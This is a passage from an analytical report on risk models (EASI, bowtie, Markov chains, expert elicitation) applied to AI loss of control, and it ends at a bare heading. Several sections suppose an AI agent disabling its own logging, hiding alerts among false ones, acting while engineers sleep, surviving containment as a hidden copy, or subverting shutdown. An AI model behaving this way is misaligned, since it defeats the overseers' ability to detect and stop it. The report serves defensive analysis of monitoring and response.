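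A site manager who looked only at the overall chance of detection would probably spend money on the wrong sensor. A perfect vault sensor would raise that chance to 100% but add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of interruption. Improving the fence sensor's chance of detection from 30% to 50% would raise overall detection by only one percentage point, to 97.5%, but would raise the chance of interruption from 51% to 64%.

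Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a Sandia training course, defines the critical detection point as the last sensor on the path where the guards' response time is shorter than the time the intruder still needs. In the example it is the door, where the intruder still needs 5.25 minutes and the guards need five; an alarm from the vault comes too late.

The course used a simplified version of EASI that treats all these times as fixed. The probability of interruption is then the chance of detection at or before the critical detection point, which here is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This version is easier to explain, but a small delay can change its result sharply when the guards have little time to spare. If they took 20 seconds longer, the critical detection point would move back to the fence and the probability would drop from 0.65 to 0.30. Under the full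 formula, the same delay lowers it from 0.51 to 0.45.

The critical detection point depends on how long guards and intruders take, so some later models let it vary. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) uses Monte Carlo simulation over many paths with moving critical detection points. Tsvetkov proposed simulating guards and intruders separately and finding the point for each scenario.

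EASI accounts for a purposeful opponent only through the analyst's choice of path. Matter rates a whole site by its weakest path, which takes a lot of work to find by hand on a large site. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) describes a program that checked every possible path and listed the ten most vulnerable.

The model keeps detection probabilities fixed even on the worst path, but a well-informed intruder would try to lower them. It doesn't count time spent before the first sensor, so the intruder can prepare there at length without raising the chance of interruption. Past the critical detection point, the intruder can make as much noise as necessary because a response would come too late. Suppose careful preparation lowers the probability of detection at the fence to 0.1 and at the door to 0.2. Overall detection falls only from 0.965 to 0.93, but the probability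 of interruption falls by more than half, to about 0.24.

### Protection time and dwell time in computer security

Winn Schwartau, an information-security consultant, made a similar comparison for computer networks, and Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented it in the journal *Computers & Security*. His rule is

P > D + R,

where P is the time that the protection holds an attacker up, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. It is the condition for a timely shutdown from earlier, with P in place of Th.

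Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection, so P is zero. Detection and the police response together take 121 seconds, so the thieves have that long to work. He had difficulty applying the rule to networks because nobody could measure P. According to IT World Canada, he believed that nobody could fully trust protection for this reason. He therefore concentrated on making D + R as short as possible. Elsewhere, he wrote about this exposure time as the measure of risk.

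Shortening measurable delays is sensible, but exposure time alone isn't enough to judge whether the defence works. That also depends on how long the intruder needs, since two minutes might be too short to crack a safe but more than enough to empty a display case.

Security companies publish figures for D, which they call dwell time. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines it as the number of days an attacker is in the victim's environment before detection. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found a median of 14 days in its 2025 investigations, compared with 146 in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days.

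Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a much lower median of three days across 661 cases, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos already monitored and five for those who called in its incident-response team. Neither company sampled intrusions at random, so the gap between 14 days and three probably reflects differences between their clients as much as any other factor.

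Neither number is a good substitute for Td. Both leave out intrusions that nobody has found. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers, usually because they wanted money. The dwell time in those cases ends when the attackers choose to announce themselves, so it is a poor measure of how well the victim's monitoring worked. The start date can also be missing, because some intrusions last longer than the victim keeps logs. Mandiant found that intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

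Sophos's figures on data theft are more useful because they compare detection with harm. Attackers typically copied data out about 79 hours after the attack began, and detection came 1.87 hours later. To prevent the theft, these organisations would have needed to detect the attack earlier by 1.87 hours plus the time they needed to cut off access.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

EASI's basic structure suits AI agents well, since an agent also has to complete tasks in sequence while monitors watch some of them. The inputs are harder to supply and would have to come from measurements, such as StepShield's tests of when monitors raise alarms, or from the record of a real case, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

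Suppose an agent gets through the three layers ten times as fast as the human intruder, while the response still takes five minutes. The sensors still detect it with probability 0.965, but the chance of interruption falls below one in a thousand. No critical detection point remains, because even an alarm at the fence is too late.

Some stages of human intrusions already run this fast. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Harm may come later, since the second group may wait before using its access, but defenders can no longer count on having eight hours to respond to a minor alert before the hand-off.

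An operator can replace the guards or add delay. Bennett and Sasser noted that anything that can hold up the adversary could serve as a response force. A program that revokes an agent's access within a second would qualify. Delay helps only after a monitor has had a chance to detect the agent. If an operator scans outgoing files and then holds them for ten minutes, an engineer has ten minutes to cancel the transfer. The same wait before any monitoring would give the engineer no extra time.

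EASI's assumption that times are normally distributed fails for people on call. Suppose an engineer answers nine alerts out of ten in five minutes, but sleeps through the tenth and answers it after eight hours. The mean response time is 52.5 minutes and the standard deviation is 142.5 minutes. If the agent needs another 30 minutes, the true chance of a timely response is 0.90, but EASI's formula gives 0.43. If the agent needs only three minutes, the true chance is zero, but the formula gives 0.36. A modeller should instead run a simulation using the recorded response times.

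EASI also treats the guards' response time as independent of the intruder's timing. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Random timing would put about 70% outside a working week of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. An agent that could tell when the engineers were asleep could also act then, so a response time averaged over the whole day would be too optimistic.

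EASI models one intruder on one path, but an operator may face many copies of an agent at once. Suppose five copies each have an independent 0.51 chance of being interrupted. If responders can stop only the copy that set off the alarm, the chance of stopping all five is about 3.5%. If one timely alarm instead leads them to revoke a credential that all the copies need, and the copies started together, the chance is about 97%. Running more copies can therefore help either the agent or the responders, depending on how many copies a single shutdown stops. However, copies of the same model may choose the same approach and evade the same monitors, in which case the chance of stopping them all by revoking a shared credential stays near 0.51.

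The list of paths is also less reliable than at a nuclear site, where an intruder has to cross every ring of fences and walls. Engineers can search for paths only through the accounts and connections they know an agent can reach. An undiscovered software flaw can add a path that skips all three layers, and the calculation will not account for it.

The model's most serious failure is its assumption that the intruder can't influence the guards. Matter leaves experts to assess disabled sensors, broken communications and diverted guards by working through attack scenarios. The course also treats insiders separately, using worksheets instead of EASI, because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass parts of the system. A company's own AI agent is closer to an insider than to an outside intruder. It starts with valid credentials, and it might be able to stop the logging program or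 hide the real alert among false ones. P(C) would then depend on what the agent does, so a value measured in routine tests could be far too high.

Mandiant reports that human attackers clear system logs to hide what they have done. It recommends sending logs immediately to a central store and raising an alert if they stop arriving. An operator could do the same with an AI agent's logs, so that the agent would trigger the alert if it switched off its own logging. The operator could keep the store, the alert and the off switch on accounts that the agent has no permission to use.

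## A 2026 barrier model of losing control of AI

EASI covers a single break-in that lasts a few minutes. Other analysts have used fault trees and event trees to study the much larger question of whether people could lose control of advanced AI altogether.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. The catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Such an AI has to be possible, someone has to build an early version that can improve itself, and containment has to fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting. The tree contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They labelled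 some branches "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether one safeguard would be enough or several had to work together.

The tree represents time only through the speed at which the AI improves itself. It has one branch for improvement too fast for anyone to intervene and another for improvement slow enough that people can, but no way to represent the difference between a day's warning and a year's.

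Barrett and Baum saw no fundamental obstacle to using established risk methods, since an AI catastrophe would still result from a series of events and human decisions. They called for later work to add numbers with care, and another group did so ten years later.

### Six threats and seventeen barriers

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, uses a bowtie diagram to estimate the chance that humans lose control of AI by 2070. The diagram has a fault tree on the left, an event tree on the right and a single "top event" in the middle, which here is the loss of human control.

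On the left are six threats:

- an AI that rapidly improves itself
- an AI that seeks power and resources
- deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides goals its developers would reject
- loss of corrigibility, in which an AI stops accepting correction
- subverted shutdown mechanisms
- malicious use by people

Each threat has two or three preventive barriers, such as sandboxing or international agreements. The right side shows six consequences: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and cascading failures across systems. Each consequence has two or three barriers meant to limit the damage.

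The path for subverted shutdown shows how the calculation works. These are the values in the preprint's Appendix B, with the products added:

| Element | Low | Most likely | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI subverts shutdown mechanisms | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Hardware failsafe fails | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Redundant kill switches fail | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Limits on computing power and model size fail | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
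| Product | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

The preprint gives the preventive barriers failure probabilities of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. It uses a triangular distribution for each row, with a probability density that rises linearly from the low value to the most likely one and then falls linearly to the high value. Each of 1,000 Monte Carlo runs draws a value for every input, multiplies the values along each of the six paths and adds the six products. At the most likely values, the paths contribute 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 1.5, 2.2 and 2.5 percentage points, or 12.4% in total. The simulation's median is slightly higher, at 12.8%, because some of the threat ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

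Unlike a draw in the earlier simulation, a run produces a probability and doesn't play out an incident.

The inputs come from surveys, books, reports and web pages, and many are loose inferences. The 0.6 chance that sandboxing fails rests largely on a web page about role-playing games in which someone playing an AI tries to persuade a human guard to release it. Several other values have ranges with "no direct quote" behind them, according to the notes. The model also uses 0.45 as the chance that access controls fail, which may be the wrong way round, because the note for that value lists them as preventing about 45% of proliferation.

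### Why shutdown seems to matter so little

The 90% interval runs from 11.3% to 14.4%. A further test set every input in a group to its low or high value. Changing all six threat probabilities had the largest effect, moving the result to between 8.2% and 17.9%. Alignment techniques, the methods meant to keep an AI pursuing its developers' goals, moved it to between 11.5% and 14.1%. Shutdown mechanisms and international governance each changed it by only 5% to 6% of its value, or about 0.7 percentage points. Access controls had the smallest effect.

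The low ranking of off switches is weak evidence against investing in them, because the hardware failsafe and kill switches appear on only one of the model's six paths. Even perfect ones could remove only about two percentage points. In the model, nobody can use a kill switch against an AI that is improving itself or seeking power. If the same two barriers were on all six paths, the total at the most likely values would fall from 12.4% to 6.2%. It is doubtful that they would work equally well against every threat, as this calculation assumes, but the difference shows how much the ranking depends on which paths include them.

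The model also includes a global emergency shutdown, which fails with probability 0.7. It comes after the top event and guards against only one of the six consequences. The sensitivity tests covered only the left side of the diagram, so they can't show how much an emergency shutdown would help once people had lost control.

### How independent draws narrow the interval

The sensitivity results look inconsistent with the interval. Varying the threats alone gives results between 8.2% and 17.9%, yet the interval is only 3.1 percentage points wide, even though it is supposed to include uncertainty about both the threats and the barriers.

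The simulation draws each input independently. When one threat comes out high, another usually comes out low, so much of the variation cancels in the total. If six terms each have standard deviation s, their sum has a standard deviation of √6 × s, or about 2.4s, when they vary independently, and 6s when they all move together.

The appendix contains enough information to calculate the effect:

| Which inputs vary | Approximate 90% interval if independent | Approximate 90% interval if they move together |
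| --- | --- | --- |
| The six threats only | 11.5% to 14.3% | 9.6% to 16.4% |
| All threats and preventive barriers | 11.1% to 14.8% | 6.4% to 23.5% |

Every individual input has the same range in both columns. Only the link between the inputs changes, and in the bottom row it makes the interval more than four times as wide. (The independent interval in that row is also somewhat wider than the one the preprint reports, and 1,000 runs should be enough to rule out chance as the reason.)

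The inputs are probably not perfectly correlated, but treating them as independent is hard to defend. Many of the values come from the same few documents, so a document that is too pessimistic will raise several inputs at once. Some barriers also appear on several paths, so the diagram's 17 preventive barriers include only 11 distinct ones. Alignment techniques appear on three paths, and each run draws a separate value for each path, so the same techniques can be strong against deception and weak against loss of corrigibility within a single run. Their effectiveness might well differ between threats, but nobody knows how well they will work against any of them, and that uncertainty is common to all the threats.

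Reactor analysts call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. Song and Kim explain in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* that reactor components fail too rarely for analysts to estimate each one's reliability separately. Analysts instead pool the data for similar components and assume that they are equally reliable, so an error in the pooled estimate affects the estimates for all of them. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) covers the problem and includes an example of what happens when analysts ignore it.

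The average changes as well, because the model multiplies uncertain numbers along each path. When they are all high together, the product rises by more than it falls when they are all low. Moving every input together raises the bowtie's average from about 12.9% to 13.6%. The increase is small here because each barrier's range extends only 0.1 either way. Modellers can avoid both errors by drawing related inputs from a joint distribution, if they can estimate how closely the inputs are related.

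### What follows from adding the threats

The paper treats the six threats as mutually exclusive, with negligible overlap, so it adds the path probabilities. But one AI could deceive its developers to gain power and then disable its off switch, and that single incident would involve three of the six threats.

Adding the path probabilities gives the highest possible total. If the paths were independent, the total would be 11.8%, which is only slightly lower. It would be 2.7% if the five less likely paths succeeded only when the most likely one did too.

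Overlap also affects how much risk a safeguard removes. In the model, eliminating deceptive alignment removes the full 2.7 percentage points. If the same AI could also escape control by disabling its off switch, eliminating the deception would remove less risk.

Adding the paths' probabilities works tolerably well only while the barriers keep each path unlikely. Without barriers, the most likely threat values add up to 89% and the high values to 128%, which is impossible for a probability.

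The assumption that barriers fail independently has the opposite effect. An AI that has subverted one shutdown mechanism may find the next one easier to defeat, but the model simply multiplies their failure probabilities. The beta-factor model used for reactors could correct part of this. In the extreme case, where the strongest barrier on each path fails only when all the others do, the total at the most likely values would be 38%, three times the published figure. The preprint does not show whether the overlap between threats or the dependence between barriers matters more, so the headline figure could be wrong in either direction.

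### The severity score

The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.96, and labels it "conditional on the top event". A reader would take this to mean that the outcome is usually mild even after people lose control.

The stated formula instead multiplies, for each consequence, the probability of losing control, the failure probabilities of the barriers against that consequence, and a severity rating. It then adds the six results. The severity ratings run from 7 to 10, and the sum without the probability of losing control is about 14.1. Multiplying that by the probability, 0.128, gives 1.80, close to the reported 1.85. The score is therefore low mainly because the model puts the chance that people keep control at 87%.

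Dropping the first factor doesn't give a usable score either. The result, 14.1, is off the scale because the formula adds up the severities of consequences that can happen together. A better measure would be the severity of the worst consequence. If the consequences are independent, at least one follows a loss of control about 85% of the time, and the worst one has an average severity of nearly 8, counting cases with no consequence as zero.

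That reverses the preprint's reassuring conclusion that the barriers would catch about 75% of the harm after a loss of control.

### The case for the method, and an earlier estimate

The paper acknowledges that its inputs are subjective and highly uncertain. Its assumptions include that barriers are independent and threats are mutually exclusive, and it notes that assuming independence may understate correlated failures. Its main argument for the bowtie is that it makes the causal paths visible and gives others a model to refine as new data arrive. This is a fair point, since anyone who disputes a value can change it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible when an expert only answers "10%".

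Their claim that the narrow interval reflects "model consistency" is much weaker, since the interval is narrow largely because of how they drew the inputs. They are also reassured that the result agrees with expert estimates, although they derived many of the inputs from the same literature. TD_Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, illustrates this kind of mistake with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who refused to count a report as corroborated when he had only heard the same story by two routes.

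TD_Pilditch, who models complex inference problems and doesn't claim expertise in AI, built a Bayesian network to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its structure is based on criminal trials. For a catastrophe to happen, someone has to build the AGI, and it must have means (enough power), motive (misaligned goals) and opportunity (escape from human control). One uncertainty can affect several of these conditions. For example, if the people deploying the AGI don't understand the surrounding system, both misaligned goals and escape from control become more likely. The simulation draws 10,000 samples for each year.

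The resulting estimate is 5.32% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 3.42 percentage points. It can't be compared directly with the bowtie's 12.8%, because it assumes that someone has built an AGI and measures existential catastrophe, not loss of control. The original version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* also gave an estimate of 1.68% without assuming that an AGI exists. Dividing 1.68% by 5.32% implies about a 32% chance that someone builds an AGI by 2070.

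The closest match in the bowtie is the branch for human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. The probability that all the barriers on this branch fail is 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5, or 0.23, and multiplying by 0.128 gives 2.9%. The two models therefore differ by less than a factor of two on roughly comparable outcomes, compared with a factor of 2.4 between their headline figures. This closer agreement is weak evidence that either model is right, because both take values from the same 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

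TD_Pilditch's uncertainty is proportionally much wider. One reason is that the probability of an AGI having access to systems through which it could cause a catastrophe is put at 20%, give or take 14 percentage points. No barrier in the bowtie has a range nearly as wide relative to its value.

### A shutdown that works but comes too late

Neither model tracks the timing of an incident. TD_Pilditch's network recalculates its probabilities each year but leaves out how events in one year would affect the next. The bowtie covers a single period, from the present to 2070, so its 12.8% could come from a steady risk of 0.3% a year or from one dangerous decade followed by thirty safe years.

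The bowtie gives redundant kill switches a 0.6 chance of failure and treats each switch as either working or not, without accounting for how many hours a shutdown takes. In the first example, the shutdown mechanism never broke, but it took six hours and almost always came too late when the harm took an hour on average. A mechanism's failure probability therefore means little without an estimate of how fast the harm develops.

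An analyst could include the chance of a late response in the failure probability, as Rasmussen's team did for the return of grid power. One note in the bowtie's appendix suggests that AI systems may outpace human overrides, and another that warnings may come late. But the model has no variable for delay, so it can't show how much risk an operator would avoid by cutting the response time from six hours to three.

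The bowtie also treats monitoring as a complete safeguard. On the paths for deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility, monitoring fails half the time and stops the threat by itself the other half. In practice, someone has to act on the alarm. On the shutdown path, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the hardware failsafe and the kill switches works. If these were the only ways to act on the alarm, monitoring and shutdown would both succeed about 31% of the time (0.5 × 0.61), so the step would fail with probability 0.69 instead of 0.5. Any delay would raise that probability further.

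The bowtie has a single top event, so people have either kept control or lost it. This leaves out the period in which timing matters most, when the AI is already causing harm but people can still stop it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes three degrees of losing control, including a "bounded" one that covers events that do great damage and are hard but not impossible to contain. A model of shutdown needs at least one state between control and its complete loss, and a rate at which incidents leave that state.

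## A 2025 Markov model that borrows data from similar hazards

A Markov chain can include the stage between control and complete loss of control, which the bowtie leaves out. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses such chains to estimate how a company's losses change when AI takes over some steps of its work. There are few records of AI failures, so the method borrows figures from similar processes.

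### Reading the outcome and the duration from one chain

The smallest useful chain has three states: an agent is misbehaving, staff have contained it, or it has done irreversible harm. The last two are absorbing. In an example with made-up numbers, on each day of misbehaviour staff contain the agent with probability 0.3, the agent does irreversible harm with probability 0.1, and nothing changes with probability 0.6.

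Each day, an incident has a 0.1 chance of causing harm and a 0.3 chance of being contained. Days on which neither happens don't affect the outcome, so 25% of incidents (0.1 out of 0.4) end in harm. If the daily chance of containment falls by half, to 0.15, the share rises to 40% (0.1 out of 0.25).

The same numbers give the time to absorption, which is how long an incident lasts before it ends either way. The average is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 days, and with the weaker containment it is 1/(1 − 0.75), or four days. Shorter incidents can still be more likely to end in harm. If the daily chance of harm doubled to 0.2 in the original chain, incidents would last two days on average, but 40% of them would end in harm.

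Perrier represents AI in a chain either by changing the transition probabilities, as above, or by adding states for new kinds of failure. For example, suppose that one containment in five is false because a copy of the agent keeps running after staff close the incident. These incidents go into an added state, "thought contained". Each day, an incident in that state has a 0.1 chance of returning to "misbehaving" because someone notices the copy, a 0.1 chance of causing irreversible harm, and a 0.8 chance of staying there.

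With two unfinished states, the calculation needs a matrix. Let Q hold the daily probabilities of moving between the unfinished states, and let I be the identity matrix. Then (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of days an incident spends in each state:

| Starting state | Days misbehaving | Days thought contained | Time to absorption | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaving | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 days | 35% |
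| Thought contained | 1.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 days | 68% |

The time to absorption for each row is the sum of its days. The chance of harm is the sum of the days in each state multiplied by that state's daily chance of harm. By this calculation, false containments raise the overall chance of harm from 25% to 35%, and an incident that staff have wrongly closed is much more dangerous than one they are still working on.

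### Copulas for delays that go wrong together

A chain suits a process with distinct states. For continuous quantities such as delays and costs, Perrier uses copulas. A copula describes how several quantities move together without changing their individual distributions. In the common Gaussian version, a computer draws correlated numbers from a normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and finds the value at that percentile in the corresponding quantity's distribution.

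If the detection delay and the response delay are independent, both fall in their worst 5% in 0.25% of incidents. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. A model with independent delays would miss most of the incidents in which both delays are long, for instance because a network failure holds up both the alarm and the engineer.

The type of copula also matters. Under the Gaussian copula, when one delay is in its worst 5%, the other has about a 24% chance of being in its worst 5% too. For the worst one in 1,000, that chance falls to about 5%. Under a t-copula, another type Perrier lists, the chance levels off at about 31% as the delays get more extreme (with the same correlation and three degrees of freedom). It would be hard to tell from ordinary incidents which copula is right, because the two differ most in cases that a company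 may never have seen.

### Perrier's warehouse example

Perrier demonstrates the approach on a supply chain with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The simulation compares a version without AI, one with AI only in picking, and one with AI at every stage. All the inputs are hypothetical, although the shapes of the non-AI distributions are common in the literature.

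| Stage | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, rarely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast error, % | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 15 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.7 |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto, with very long delays possible |
| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

The rare case has a 2% probability for forecasting and picking. The paper omits the copula's correlations, the chain's transition probabilities and several of the values for rare failures, so readers can't reproduce the results from it.

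Perrier runs one Monte Carlo simulation with a copula and another with a Markov chain, and reports two measures of large losses. The 95% value at risk is the loss that only 5% of runs exceed, and the expected shortfall is the average loss in those runs.

| Method and version | Mean | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copula, no AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula, AI picking | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
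| Copula, full AI | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain, AI picking | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain, full AI | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula results, full AI lowers value at risk by 29% but raises expected shortfall by 25%, because the rare failures are worse. One measure of risk isn't enough, because a manager who looked only at value at risk would call full AI safer.

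Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean and makes extreme losses more likely, but the mean falls only in the copula simulation and rises in the Markov chain. Neither simulation is evidence about real warehouses, because Perrier assumed that AI failures would be rare and severe.

The copula example also has problems. The average errors and times without AI add up to 13.1, close to the reported mean of 12.97, so the total appears to be a plain sum of a percentage and two times. If so, a forecast that is 15% too low cancels out 15 units of delay. The "extreme" AI forecasting errors average 3.7, while ordinary AI errors average about 8 in size. These problems don't undermine copulas or Markov chains as methods, but a company would need to fix them before entering its own data.

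### Borrowing a lookalike distribution

A lookalike distribution is data from a similar phenomenon, used where AI data are missing. Rasmussen's team did much the same for reactor parts. Perrier suggests two ways to adapt the borrowed data.

One option is to add rare failures by hand. An analyst might use the picking times of conventional warehouse robots for 98% of cases and draw the other 2% from a distribution with much longer delays. Experts choose the 2% and the length of the delays, so no data supports the part of the model that matters most for disasters.

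The other way is to start with the old distribution, refit it as AI records arrive, and test whether its shape still matches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the model and the data. It is poor at detecting rare failures. If the model is right about 98% of cases, its curve and the true one differ by at most two percentage points, and it would take roughly 4,600 records for a gap that small to be significant at the usual 5% level. The Anderson–Darling test, which Perrier also mentions, gives more weight to extremes, but no test can detect a failure that isn't in the data. If a kind of failure occurs 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that fifty records will include no examples of it.

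An appendix proposes asking a language model for synthetic records in the meantime. The sample prompt requests five forecast errors from a system that is usually accurate but "occasionally produces large outliers". That wording contains the assumption the records are supposed to check, so agreement between the records and the assumption would be very weak evidence for it.

### Testing one lookalike

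Perrier asks only that the source be a "comparable" process, which leaves the analyst to decide what counts as similar. A process can resemble AI in one respect and not in another, so it makes sense to ask about four things separately:

- frequency: do incidents start for similar reasons, and at a similar rate per task or per day?
- severity: would the same event do about as much damage?
- detection: would the same people and tools notice it as quickly?
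- dependence: are several incidents as likely to happen together?

Consider data theft by human criminals as a lookalike for a company's own AI agent copying customer files to an outside server.

The frequency of thefts by humans is a poor guide to how often an AI agent will cause incidents. The number of thefts depends on how many criminals there are and how often they attack, whereas an agent's incidents depend on how many tasks it runs and how often it departs from its instructions. The human figures are also unreliable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers reveal little about failed attempts and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

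The borrowed data match best on severity, because customers whose records reach a stranger lose much the same privacy whoever copied the files, and the company has to notify them either way. An analyst should still leave out ransom payments, which depend on a criminal demanding money.

Data on human intruders only partly match the detection of an AI agent. The same staff may watch the same logs, but the agent has valid credentials and may finish in seconds. The choice of human data also makes a large difference. Sophos found a median of three days before detection, and Mandiant found 14. If detection always led to immediate containment and the daily rate were constant, the chance of containment each day would be 0.21 using Sophos's median and 0.05 using Mandiant's. With the 0.1 daily chance of harm from the first chain, 33% of incidents would end in harm using Sophos's median and 67% using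 Mandiant's.

The borrowed data is least suited to estimating how AI incidents depend on one another. Criminal groups can exploit the same software flaw at many companies, but they still have to attack their victims one after another. A faulty update to an AI model could change the behaviour of every copy on the same day. Insurers who applied the correlation between human thefts to AI incidents could badly underestimate how many claims might arrive together.

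So an analyst could borrow the cost of a leaked database from human thefts, but would need another source for the other three.

### Expert estimates tied to benchmarks

Expert judgement is the main alternative. Murray and colleagues set out a method for using it at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack.
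2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values for a world where AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Match each value to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if an AI system could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
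6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network using Monte Carlo simulation.

For each value, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them privately, without having to agree.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a single step, the chance that a crime group creates and deploys working malware inside a large company. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each with the fastest human team's solving time. The experts considered five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the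 hardest its AI could solve.

They put the chance at 30–35% with the language models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the second range would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6. The evidence is thin because only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes per puzzle, and their answers diverged widely. The organisers also excluded responses from two experts who had misunderstood the question.

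The later cybercrime study was much more thorough, but it shows how much work the method requires. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and then revise them. To cover all nine scenarios, the study used a language model to simulate five security experts, and one human specialist reviewed its answers.

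On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI available in 2025 would reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers. The other reason is that the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

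Each simulation run takes all its values from the same expert, so the method keeps related estimates together, unlike the bowtie. It leaves out other links, such as a higher chance of success attracting more attackers. Murray and colleagues considered copulas but left them out for simplicity. They expect to underestimate the total where extreme losses dominate, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than the full spread of outcomes.

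The third step is hard to apply to incidents in which an AI system acts on its own, because loss of control has no non-AI version to start from. The models also have no variable for delay. According to a note on one step of the ransomware scenario, small companies may not act on an alert in time, so the response delay is included in the attacker's chance of success. Experts could estimate delays directly. If a panel put the daily chance of containment in the first chain between 0.15 and 0.3, that would imply that between 25% and 40% of incidents end in harm.

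### Checking the numbers

SaferAI's researchers tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a security expert. They had warned him that some values might be false, and they report that he objected to all three. He rejected a cut from 90% to 25% outright, but called an increase from 70% to 90% "a little high". The test suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors, at least when he is looking for them. It can't show that the original values were right, and according to the notes beside those values, the source material is weak.

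Agreement among experts doesn't prove them right, since they may all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before the results of uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. This is probably the best check available, because a controlled study can isolate the effect of AI.

They also suggest comparing predictions with data from security companies. One of their models predicts a large rise in double extortion, in which criminals both encrypt and steal a victim's data, once AI can solve every task in another hacking benchmark. Such a rise should be visible, but its cause would be hard to establish. The Cl0p ransomware group has already moved from double extortion towards theft alone, so the number of double extortion attacks could fall even if AI were making every attacker more effective.

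A distribution borrowed from a similar hazard is easier to check in principle, because analysts can compare it with AI records of the same quantity as they come in. To check the daily probabilities in a Markov chain, they would need logs of what agents did and when each run ended. A 2026 model estimates hazard rates directly from such logs.

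## A 2026 model of agents that finish, stop or go out of scope

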